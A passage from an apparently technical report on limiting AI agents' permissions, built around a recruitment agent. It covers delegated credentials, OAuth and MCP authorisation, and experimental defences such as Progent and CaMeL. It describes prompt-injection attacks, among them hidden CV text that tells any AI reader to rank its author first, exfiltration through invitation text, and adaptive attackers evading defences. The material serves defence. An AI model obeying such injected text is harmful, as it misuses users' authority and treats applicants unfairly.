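| Check on each call | Refuses all but the 80 CVs | Refuses the recipient and the attachments |
| Credential | Refuses other vacancies, if the database offers so narrow a scope | Does not stop it, since the scope covers any recipient |
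| Service's own access control | Refuses all but the recruiter's 900 CVs | Does not stop it, since the recruiter may email anyone |
| Sandbox and network rules | No effect unless the agent runs code | No effect on the email tool, but can block an upload by code |

Several layers limit how many CVs the agent can read. If the check on each call failed completely, a narrow database credential would still limit the agent to 80 CVs. With a broad credential, the database would limit it to the recruiter's 900. An agent that used one powerful account for all users could read all 3,000.

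Sending the email is much less protected. Of the system's five kinds of control, only the check on each call stops it, so if that whole check failed, the stranger would receive whatever files the agent had collected. The provider could add a second barrier by requiring the recruiter to approve each email, or by giving the agent its own mail account and having the mail service reject attachments sent from it.

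An attacker who understood the system could tell the agent to send the files to the applicant who wrote the CV, rather than to a stranger, because that applicant is on the list of permitted recipients. The rule about recipients would allow the message, and only the ban on attachments would keep the files in the system. The attacker could get around that ban by having the agent copy the other applicants' details into the text of the invitation. To prevent this, the developer would have to replace the general email tool with one that sends a fixed invitation and lets the model choose only the applicant and the time.

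That tool gives the model no field for another person's data. The model can still invite the wrong applicant, because choosing whom to invite is part of the task.

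## Whose authority does an agent use?

An agent sends a credential with every call to a service, and the service uses it to determine what to allow. This may be the user's login, the agent's own account, or a delegated credential that identifies both user and agent. The choice determines whether the service itself can limit the agent to actions that are within both the user's rights and the agent's maximum permissions and that the task requires, or must leave that to software closer to the model.

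### Three ways to give an agent authority

The recruiter in the earlier example is responsible for 12 vacancies and may open 900 of her employer's 3,000 CVs. The simplest way to connect an agent to the applicant database is to let it use her session, by giving it her password or running it in a browser where she is logged in. The database then treats the agent as the recruiter. It would accept a request to delete every application for her 12 vacancies, because she has permission to do that. If the request comes from an instruction hidden in a CV, the agent is a confused deputy, because the applicant who wrote the instruction has no such permission and is using hers.

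Borrowed logins also make an agent's actions hard to trace. In a March 2026 comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, describes private equity firms whose AI assistants logged in to email and document systems as partners of the firm, and insurance companies whose agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. All of this activity was recorded in the logs as the people's own, so an investigator could not tell whether the person or the agent was responsible for a harmful action.

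The usual alternative is a service account, a type of non-human identity (an account or credential that belongs to software). An agent that serves every recruiter through one service account needs access to all 3,000 CVs and the salary ranges, so a recruiter can use it to reach records she isn't allowed to open herself. The application could check her rights before making the request, but it would need its own accurate copy of the database's access rules, and one mistake in that copy could expose everything.

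A delegated credential shows that the agent is acting for this recruiter, so the database can refuse any action that either the agent or the recruiter is not allowed to take.

| Arrangement | What the database can allow | What its log can show |
|---|---|---|
| User's session | Everything the recruiter may do, including deletions | The recruiter |
| Service account | Everything the agent needs for any recruiter, including all 3,000 CVs and salary ranges | The agent, but not who asked |
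| Delegated credential | Only what both may do, reduced further by the credential's scope | The recruiter and the agent |

Delegation gives the service the information it needs to keep an agent within the rights of the user who makes the request, a measure that Nannini and colleagues derive from the AI Act. It does not stop an attacker from misusing a permission that the user and the agent share.

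### Identity checks at a consumer lender

Companies often choose a service account because their access systems offer nothing narrower. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes this happening at a US consumer credit business that used agents for "Know Your Customer" checks, which establish who an applicant is.

Before the agents were introduced, automated rules and human reviewers handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. In the new system, a coordinating agent had other agents verify identity documents, retrieve credit bureau data, look up the rules on bank transfers and decide whether the applicant needed further checks. It then recommended passing, rejecting or referring the case. About four in five cases finished the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers, who completed them within a week.

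The tools for these steps initially had broad service-account permissions. The company's access system assigned permissions by role, on the assumption that each role belonged to an employee with defined duties. It could not tie a credential to one agent's task, so the agents received production accounts with far more access than a single identity check required. An access review found permissions that were not justified by any role. Nobody had abused a tool, but the auditors treated the excess access itself as a control failure. Guda and colleagues add that such excess would put a deployer in breach of Article 26 of the AI Act.

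The auditors also found that the tools' logs did not record which case each call belonged to. The company could see that an agent had retrieved a document, but could not reliably connect the retrieval to a particular applicant's rejection. This was also a legal problem, because US law requires lenders to give applicants the actual reasons for a refusal.

The company made the layer through which agents call tools into an enforcement point. In the reference procedure that Guda and colleagues give for such a layer, the software checks each call in this order:

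1. It asks an authorisation engine whether this agent may use this capability of this tool on this case.
2. It checks that the data may cross the boundary to the tool, and that the agent is relying on an approved and current policy.
3. It records the call before running it, and records the result afterwards.

If any check fails, the software logs the refusal and sends the case to a person. In the lender's system, every call also had to carry the case number, so auditors could reconstruct the series of calls for any applicant. The developers had to modify and retest every existing tool to make this work.

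The procedure is stricter than the same paper's definition of least privilege, which requires only that the agent's role and workflow allow the capability. An agent checking one applicant could request another applicant's credit report and still meet that definition, unless the authorisation engine uses the case number it receives. The checks also fail if someone assigns the wrong permissions to a role or if a script calls a tool directly.

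The deployment's most consequential failure happened even though the permissions were correct. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but a reviewer had not yet approved the new document for the agents' use. The agents kept running the old check on these applicants until internal auditors noticed.

The paper covers a single unnamed institution whose audit records are confidential, and it gives no figures for how much the agents' permissions shrank. It is useful as an example of agents having too much access because the access system could not express the right limit, even though no single developer was careless.

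### Delegation with OAuth

OAuth is the main standard for letting one program use another service on a person's behalf without her password. For the recruitment agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent's application sends the recruiter's browser to an authorisation server, the software that issues tokens, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. She logs in there, sees which application is asking for which permissions, and gives or refuses her consent.
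3. If she consents, the server returns a one-time code. The application exchanges the code for an access token, and proves with a secret that it started the request, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
4. The application attaches the token to each call, and the database checks it before responding.

This token may identify only the recruiter. To get one that also identifies the agent, the application can use token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define in a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), known as RFC 8693. The application sends the authorisation server one token that represents the recruiter and another that represents the agent. The server checks both and can issue a new token with these contents:

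| Field | Example | Effect at the applicant database |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The recruiter | The database applies her access rights |
| Actor | The recruitment agent | The database applies the agent's ceiling and logs both names |
| Audience | The applicant database | Other services should reject the token |
| Scope | Read CVs, save scores | The database refuses deletions |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | A stolen copy soon stops working |

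The database still has to check whether the recruiter may open the particular CV, because "read CVs" does not specify a vacancy.

Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation and contrast it with impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the recruiter. An impersonation token can have a narrow scope and expire quickly, so it is safer than her full session, but the database cannot distinguish the agent's actions from hers. Delegation is possible only if the application sends a token for the agent, and even then the authorisation server may decide whether to include both identities in the new token.

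The new token is also largely independent of the old one. If the recruiter withdraws her consent, the server can cancel her original token, but RFC 8693 does not require it to cancel tokens already obtained in exchange for it. Those tokens may keep working until they expire, which is a good reason to make them short-lived. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

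Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced. In MCP, the agent's application is a client, and the program that offers the tools is a server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current access rules, which date from 28 July 2026 and build on OAuth.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. The specification says that servers reached over the web should follow its authorisation rules if they support authorisation. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate directly with the client should instead take credentials from their environment. An agent can therefore use MCP correctly with no access control, or with a permanent key stored on a laptop.

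For web servers that follow the rules, the strictest requirements concern the token's audience. A client must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. If the server needs data from another service, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it from passing on the client's token, so it must obtain a separate one. Otherwise, someone who stole a token for one service could use the server to reach another, and the second service's log might show the wrong program as the source of the request.

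Another rule addresses a confused deputy attack that needs no prompt injection. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service, such as a file store, under a single fixed identity. A user approves the connection once, and the file store saves a cookie in her browser to record the approval. An attacker registers a client with the MCP server and sends her a link. When she clicks it, the file store finds the cookie, skips the consent page, and sends the access code to the attacker's address. The MCP server must therefore ask for the user's consent separately for each client, and show her the client's name and the permissions it requests.

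The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is less strict about the breadth of permissions. Its specification recommends least privilege but doesn't require it. When a server refuses a request that has no token, it should list the scopes the client needs. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope the server publishes. The reason given in the MCP guidance is that a general-purpose client cannot judge individual scopes, so the authorisation server and the user should make the choice. This fallback keeps permissions narrow only if the server publishes a minimal set, and the same guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

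A client that lacks a permission can ask for it later through what the specification calls step-up authorisation, so the user does not have to grant everything at the start. When the server refuses a request, it lists the missing scopes, and the client requests a new token that covers them along with all the scopes it requested before. The procedure only adds permissions, so an agent that needed to send email once at nine o'clock may still have that permission at noon.

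According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision also required clients to check which authorisation server a response came from when the response contains that information. This protects against a malicious server that tries to collect another server's tokens. However, the Model Context Protocol's rules do not draw on the token exchange standard, so a company can follow all the rules and still have no record, beyond the first server, of which agent is acting for which person.

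### Credentials issued for one task

Just-in-time credentials limit how long an agent holds a permission. The agent starts with few or no permissions, and an issuing service gives it a token when a step requires one. With this approach, the split between reading CVs and sending invitations would also apply to the recruitment agent's credentials. It might receive access to 80 CVs for ten minutes, and permission to send five invitations only after it has saved its scores.

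Short-lived agents are already common, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on public comments, warns that many companies don't give them equally short-lived credentials. It adds that companies do not yet use just-in-time access everywhere, even for existing systems.

The benefit depends on how the issuing service decides what access to grant. If it grants whatever the model requests, an attacker who controls the model can get more access by requesting it. The service should compare each request with the user's rights and with a description of the task that the model cannot edit. Asking the user to approve each request is a poor substitute because people readily approve frequent requests.

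Short-lived tokens do little against an attack that takes seconds. NIST also recommends binding tokens to their holder, for example through DPoP, a protocol that requires the sender to prove it has a secret key with each request. A copied token is useless without the key. Binding does not help when a prompt injection controls the agent itself, because the agent's application has the key and will supply the proof.

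### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the recruitment agent hands the booking of interviews to a scheduling agent, which in turn uses a room-booking agent. If *P*₀ is the set of permissions the recruiter has given the first agent, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets that the scheduling and room-booking agents receive, the rule for a safe chain is

*P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀

Each delegate's permissions must be a subset of the delegator's, so no agent in the chain can do anything for the recruiter that she did not allow the first one to do. This rule would let an agent pass on all its permissions, but under least privilege each delegate gets only those its task requires. The scheduling agent, for example, needs the interviewers' free hours and five applicants' names, but no CVs.

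Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, and they do not enforce the rule. An agent cannot normally remove permissions from a token before passing it on, so it has to hand over all of them or ask an authorisation server for a new token. If the scheduling agent has its own powerful service account, it can ignore the token it received and use that account. The calendar service accepts any valid credential with sufficient scope and cannot compare it with what the recruiter originally allowed.

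In a token exchange, the new token may have a smaller scope than the old one, but RFC 8693 does not require this. A token can also list earlier agents in the chain, but these are "informational only", and a service must decide on access using only the subject, the current actor and the token's other main fields. If an unapproved agent took part two steps earlier, the calendar's log could show it, but the standard does not allow the calendar to refuse the request for that reason. RFC 8693 therefore leaves enforcement to the authorisation server, which has to compare the permissions at every exchange.

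The subset rule also has to cover the answers agents send back. If a delegate with wider access puts salary figures in its reply, the recruiter learns them even though her own token doesn't give her access to them.

### Why narrow limits are hard to apply

An employer that wants to delegate narrow permissions often cannot, because many existing services offer only coarse scopes, such as "send email". An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detail, so an application could request permission to send five messages to the applicants for one vacancy. But the mail service must be able to interpret and enforce those details, and the application's developer cannot add that ability.

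Long-lived keys are a worse problem because they often carry no useful limits. According to NIST, static keys give broad access to a service and do not prove who is using them, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. People still use them because they are the fastest way to get an agent working. A stolen key gives an outsider direct access to the agent's data, which is hard to reconcile with Article 15(5)'s requirement to withstand unauthorised third parties.

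Older business systems may have only one account for all outside software. An intermediary program can narrow that account's access, as in the example of the old calendar system. The program must then identify the recruiter, look up her current rights and keep its own log, because the old system cannot distinguish between users and will record every request under the same name.

Agents that operate a screen are the hardest to limit. They click and type in a website or desktop program as the user would, usually under her login, and her session has no separate scope for the agent. A website may be unable to distinguish the agent from the user. If the agent controls her logged-in browser, it may also be able to approve its own access request by clicking "allow" on an OAuth consent page. The employer can reduce the risk by giving the agent a separate account with fewer rights, if the program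 supports one. NIST notes that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login, is working on agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage.

### Standards work in 2026

NIST began its work on these problems in February with a concept paper. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. They ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's "required actions might not be fully predictable", and how to tell whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. The first phase would cover agents inside companies but not external agents from untrusted sources.

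The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November, which still described the demonstration as planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the responses and is taking further comments on a rolling basis, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"). The intended result is a practical guide with example systems. The guide would have no legal force under the AI Act.

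The OpenID Foundation has contributed AuthZEN, a common format that an enforcement point can use to send a request to a separate service, which decides whether to allow an action. An employer could use it to apply one set of rules to tools from several suppliers. AuthZEN standardises the requests and responses, but the employer still has to write the rules.

Token exchange is an established IETF standard, and newer proposals try to make it work for chains of agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent agents that act for people across organisations. In June, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposed six ways to preserve and check the list of agents through successive exchanges. They differ in how much of the list each service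 can see. Both papers are individual drafts, which anyone may submit and which have no formal standing at the IETF. McGuinness's April draft had an expiry date of 1 November. A separate proposal, Transaction Tokens, would carry information about the original authorisation along the chain to help ensure that permissions shrink at each step.

A company building a recruitment agent today can therefore use finished standards for consent, audience checks, expiry and a record of who acts for whom. But it has to program the subset rule into its own authorisation server, and can rely on the rule only for services that accept that server's tokens.

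## How well do task-specific permissions work in experiments?

A fixed list of permissions that covers every task an agent may receive grants more than any single task needs. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes such lists as typical of companies, which give an agent every tool its role might need when they first configure it. The remedy is to work out *T*, the set of privileges the current task needs, which requires a person or an automated system to write a new policy for each request.

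Excess permissions also occur in finished products. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Dropbox, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered read-only tools, but its permissions covered 50 Gmail operations, including deletion, when 32 would have been enough. These figures date from late 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

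Researchers have built several systems that narrow an agent's permissions for each task. These systems stop nearly all prompt injections in their developers' tests. They do less well in independent tests, which show that the results depend heavily on who writes the policy and how well they write it.

### How AgentDojo measures a defence

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for agents. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and later versions have more than 900. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its four settings: an office suite with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel service and the team chat program Slack. Each security case combines an ordinary request, such as summarising unread email, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server.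 The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email.

After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved or the email left. This gives two measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.
- The task completion rate, which researchers call utility, is the share of user tasks the agent finished, with or without an attack under way.

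Both are necessary, because a defence that refused every tool call would have a perfect security score and complete almost nothing.

The 2024 AgentDojo paper acknowledges that its attacks are relatively simple. Two newer benchmarks build on it. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn as having longer tasks in which plans change and some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent that ignores every instruction in a document will fail. AutoDojo keeps the environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn and adds an attacker that adapts to the defence.

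### Rules that a model writes for each request

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, has a language model write the policy and ordinary software enforce it. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules that allow or forbid particular tools with particular arguments.
2. The software compares each tool call with the rules. It refuses any call that no rule allows and tells the agent why, so the agent can try another way.
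3. After a call, the model decides whether the result might require new rules. At this point it sees the call but not the result, which could contain an attacker's text.
4. If new rules might be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes them.
5. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks whether the new rules allow anything the old ones did not. If they don't, they take effect immediately. Otherwise they need approval.

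If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect without approval only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The initial rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so someone has to approve an expansion of the rules. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the rules automatically narrow to that one recipient. A hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger would require another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

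With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on task completion. The initial rules alone, without any updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%.

However, these tests automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not restrain the agent, and the 1.0% figure mainly measures how well GPT-4o wrote rules. No attack succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. That person would have had fairly little to review, because only 6% of updates were expansions.

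### Permissions derived from existing services

MiniScope avoids asking a model which permissions a task needs. Zhu and colleagues start from the OAuth scopes that services already publish, each of which permits a known set of operations. The agent submits its plan as a list of tool calls, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that permits them all. In symbols, it chooses *x*ₛ = 1 for each scope *s* it includes and *x*ₛ = 0 for the rest, so as to

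minimise Σ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ

on the condition that at least one included scope permits each planned call. The cost *c*ₛ depends on the number of operations that scope *s* permits.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always minimize the total number of operations permitted. Suppose a plan has two calls, and the narrowest scope for each permits that call and two other operations, for a total of six. If a third scope permits both calls and only two other operations, its total is four, so the solver chooses it. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one route in the hierarchy of scopes.

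MiniScope then asks the user to refuse the scopes or to allow them once, for the session, or permanently. The agent attaches a session token to each call, and a checker replaces the token with the real credential only if the user has granted the scope, so the agent never holds the credential.

The weak point is that the scopes are minimal for the agent's plan, which may not be what the user asked for. The model that writes the plan may have read an attacker's text. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an email tells the agent to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, the solver correctly works out that this requires full access to Gmail, and the user has to notice that the permission request is too broad.

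A task may also have more than one minimal set of scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the solver's answer is unique. Counting operations is a poor way to choose between, for example, a set that lets an agent read every calendar and one that lets it edit a single calendar.

Zhu and colleagues measured how narrow MiniScope's permissions were and how much overhead they added, but not how many attacks they stopped. By design, MiniScope does not prevent misuse within a granted scope. For example, if the user has allowed the agent to send email, an attacker can still choose the recipient.

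### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL and SEAgent restrict an agent according to the origin of the information it uses. In CaMeL, a version of the "dual LLM" design, one model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance in a restricted form of Python, while a second model processes the untrusted text. An interpreter carries out the plan, records where each value came from, and can check that origin before a tool call. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), this allows finer control than a sandbox, because a sandbox that permits outgoing email cannot distinguish a legitimate message from a leak.

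For the recruitment agent, the plan might be to read the 80 CVs, score them and send a fixed invitation to the five best applicants. A hidden instruction in a CV could not add a step to that plan, but it could change a value the plan uses. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this weakness in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give a relative access to the front door, using an identity number from a message. An attacker had added text to the message that replaced the number, so the agent carried out the planned steps for the wrong person.

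A policy that restricts where values come from can prevent such a substitution, but someone has to write it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL with custom rules that accept recipients and payment amounts only from trusted fields. *MetaPI* (2026) used CaMeL's default policy, which allows every call, so all the protection came from the fixed plan. Test results for "CaMeL" can therefore describe quite different levels of protection.

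Ji and colleagues' SEAgent applies mandatory access control, a set of system-wide rules that agents cannot change. Developers label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. They also label the agents and the databases that agents retrieve text from. While the system runs, SEAgent graphs how information moves between users, agents and tools, and checks the graph against rules that forbid certain paths. One rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive actions after an agent reads unfiltered outside text.

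Because the graph includes messages between agents, SEAgent can stop one agent from using another as a confused deputy. In a case study, a web search agent from an unverified source, which had no access to the front door lock, asked a trusted agent to unlock the door. SEAgent traced the request back to the search agent and blocked the action. Ji and colleagues tested attacks between agents only through case studies, because no large benchmark existed.

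On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero. Much of this reduction comes from its rule against sensitive actions. If the developer of a recruitment agent rated the email tool as moderately sensitive, the rule would stop the agent from sending invitations in the same round of work as reading CVs, like OWASP's advice to withdraw tools once an agent has read untrusted text. The rule would not protect against CVs that the developer had labelled as trusted.

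SEAgent also allows any action that no rule forbids, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. A new kind of attack can therefore succeed until someone writes a rule against it, whereas in Progent a missing rule usually stops the agent from finishing its task.

### Who should write the policy?

| System | Source of the limits | What a model can influence | If no rule applies |
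|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model's rules for each request, plus any fixed rules from developers or users | The rules and proposed changes to them | Refuses |
| MiniScope | The services' published scopes, a solver and the user's approval | The plan from which the solver works | Refuses the call, or asks the user for the missing scope |
| CaMeL | A model's plan and a developer's rules on the origin of data | The plan and the values taken from documents | Allows the call under the default policy, if the plan includes it |
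| SEAgent | A developer's labels and rules | The labels, if a model drafts them | Allows |

Developers know what their tools do and can test a rule before anyone uses it, but they cannot foresee every request, so their rules tend to be broad. Users know what they want from the task, but few can judge a list of permissions, and they get tired of being asked. A model can write detailed rules for any request in seconds, but the limits exist because the model is unreliable, so having an unreliable model write them is circular.

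The greatest danger in having a model write permission rules is that an attacker's text could influence them. Showing the model only the trusted request before it writes the rules prevents this. Progent does this for its initial rules. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. A model predicts which permissions a task needs before it receives any text from the code repository, and the software makes this prediction the upper limit for the whole task, including any permissions given to sub-agents.

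The model can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. Zhu and colleagues gave five models a complete plan and a table of which scopes permit which operations, and asked for the narrowest set of scopes sufficient for the plan. Three leading models of 2025 found it in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models in 20% to 34%. In tasks that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted on average 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and the weakest model's permitted 2.19 times as many. Newer models probably do better, but a solver always finds the narrowest set, so there is little reason to use a model for this task.

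Zhu and colleagues trust a user's intentions but not everything in the prompt, because users paste in text from web pages and emails. If a recruiter copies an applicant's message into her request, the applicant may be able to influence the permission rules.

A third difficulty is that the request often contains too little information. "Invite the five best applicants" does not identify them, so the model either writes a broad rule about recipients or waits until the agent has read the CVs. Progent's updates allow the second option, but they bring untrusted text back into the rule-writing process. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an attacker's text in a tool result may lead Progent to relax its rules. The solver detects any relaxation, but this helps only if the approver rejects it.

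The circularity is therefore much reduced but not eliminated, because a model that writes the policy may still fail to exclude the action the attacker wants. Where this would be intolerable, developers can add fixed rules that the model cannot override, as Progent allows. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 3.9% of attacks succeeded under the model's rules, mostly because the attackers' tools had names and descriptions close to those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people reduced this to zero.

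### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops fixed attacks may still fail against a determined attacker, as the tests of model-based defences showed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested ten defences against an attacker that learns from its results. A language model writes an injection, receives only its success rate, analyses why it failed in the other cases and tries again, for six rounds. The model has no information about which defence it faces.

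These attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. A filter called PIGuard, which had blocked every fixed attack, let through 28.0% of these attacks. Progent let through 7.7%, well above the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues reported with a different model and fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Rewording an attack does not change where a value came from, so it does not help against a correctly written policy on data origin.

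The success of attacks also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks on this basis. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request specified everything, as in a change of address. The rate was 63.9% when the agent had to look up a detail, such as the amount of a bill, and 87.5% when the user had left the action itself to a document, such as a to-do list. With Progent, the rate stayed at or below 11% for all three kinds. For the most open requests, Progent's rules often allowed only reading, which protects the user but may prevent the agent from finishing the task.

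*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as both agent and policy writer. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to trick the policy writer into adding permissions succeeded less often than the standard one, at 2.6%. The researchers, who work for a security vendor, caution that their attack may have been weak, because disguising the harmful action as harmless also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They did not test attacks that use only permitted tools.

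Command-line agents are a harder case. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style defence to an agent that writes free-form shell commands, and neither measurably improved security. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that code is difficult to control by inspecting its text, since rules about tool names and arguments work best when each tool does one predictable thing.

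### The cost in tasks, time and attention

| System and test | Task completion | Computing cost | Demands on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent with GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues | Little change | No figure for delay | 6% of policy updates need approval |
| Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, Narisetty and colleagues | Falls from 45.2% to 27.1% under attack | About 15 times as many model calls | Not measured |
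| MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues | Not compared | 1% to 6% more time | Confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, in a simulation |
| CaMeL, as Narisetty and colleagues report it | 77%, against 84% without a defence | About 2.8 times as much text for the model to process | Approval for some actions based on untrusted data |
| SEAgent, Ji and colleagues | Falls from 73.0% to 68.3% on another benchmark | Less than 0.01 seconds per policy check, plus the cost of its memory component | None in the tests, where the rules block without asking |

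The two results for Progent differ mainly in task completion. With the small model, the agent could no longer finish about two-fifths of the tasks it had previously completed, while attack success remained low. A weak model writing the policy probably leaves out permissions the task needs. Because Progent refuses whatever the rules do not mention, such mistakes block legitimate work more often than they let attacks through. A security system should err in this direction, but an employer whose agent fails at half its work will be tempted to switch the rules off.

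Accounts also conflict on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the reduction comparatively modest, and *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) repeats the figures of 77% and 84%. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of five models. The 77% came from an agent that used OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, whereas Ma and colleagues' main tests used smaller models. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before seeing any data, so it should reduce task completion less with a more capable model.

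Ji and colleagues report that SEAgent helped groups of agents reach more of their users' goals in simulated travel and mortgage services, but they ran those tests without its labels and policies, so the improvement cannot be a benefit of access control. In a test with the labels and policies active, SEAgent wrongly blocked about 5% of the tasks that needed three or more tools, and none of the simpler ones. Both errors occurred when the agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment.

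MiniScope prompts the user to approve permissions, which can leave the agent with too many. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests from users with different habits. A user who always chose "allow once" had to confirm most often. One who always chose "always allow" got a few prompts at the start and none afterwards, because the agent soon held every permission it had ever needed. The agent was then back to a fixed list of permissions that was too broad for any single task. An employer could prevent this by removing the "always allow" option, but users would be interrupted more often.

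Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed criteria for judging least-privilege systems. Besides the share of attacks stopped, they recommend measuring wrongful refusals, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing access systems and whether the system preserves audit records. None of the four systems' published tests covers all of these.

### From a benchmark to a recruitment agent

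The experiments show that software outside the model can block most prompt injections while the agent still does useful work. They are much weaker evidence of how secure a particular high-risk system would be.

AgentDojo has no recruitment tasks, in which an agent routinely reads text from strangers who want something from it. AgentDojo's user is always trusted, so a high score does not show that an agent prevents one recruiter from accessing another's vacancies. Its applications are also simple. Zhu and colleagues found that simulated applications usually offer at most 20 tools, while the real ones they studied had 32 to 247 operations.

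Shi and colleagues excluded two cases in which an attacker persuades an AI travel agent to choose a different legitimate hotel, because permissions cannot prevent that. This exclusion matters for recruitment agents because the equivalent attack, a CV that persuades the agent to prefer one applicant, is among the most likely they will face.

A low attack success rate may also be due more to the model than to the defence. Fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 without any protection, so every defence that Ma and colleagues added to it appeared nearly perfect. A provider that cites such a result should also report the rate without the defence, and should test the model with and without the defence against an attacker that adapts.

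These researchers were trying to protect general assistants that might receive any request. The provider of a recruitment agent has an easier problem in one respect, because a high-risk system has a stated purpose. The agent may do only four or five kinds of task, such as scoring CVs, inviting applicants, booking rooms and sending rejections. A developer can write and test a permission template for each, and the software can fill in the vacancy and the recruiter's identity from trusted records, so the model doesn't have to write a policy. If a recruiter's request fits none of the templates, the agent can refuse it, and the provider can decide whether the product should support that task.

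## Which harms do access limits fail to stop?

Suppose one of the 80 applicants for the warehouse manager's job adds a line of white text to his CV, asking any AI system that reads it to rank him first. The recruitment agent reads the CV and saves a score of 98, although it would have given him 61 without the hidden line. The agent has permission to read CVs and save scores, so the tool list, the check on each call, the credential and the applicant database all allow both actions.

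Because of the attack, the applicant who would have come fifth loses her interview, even though nobody has exceeded a permission. Article 15(5) of the AI Act still covers the attack, so a provider that has cut every permission to the minimum has to deal with it another way.

A stricter check would not help, because the manipulated call looks like a legitimate one. Both name the same tool and vacancy, and both contain a score between 0 and 100. Software could recognise 98 as wrong only if it could work out the right score itself, in which case the employer would not need the model.

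Software around the model can still reduce the effect of hidden text. If it gives the model each CV in a separate session, hidden text can raise its author's score but cannot lower anyone else's. The software can also delete text that a human reader would not see, but the applicant might then make the same request in visible print, or describe himself in words the model tends to score highly. Every applicant writes a CV to make a good impression, so manipulation is hard to distinguish from self-promotion.

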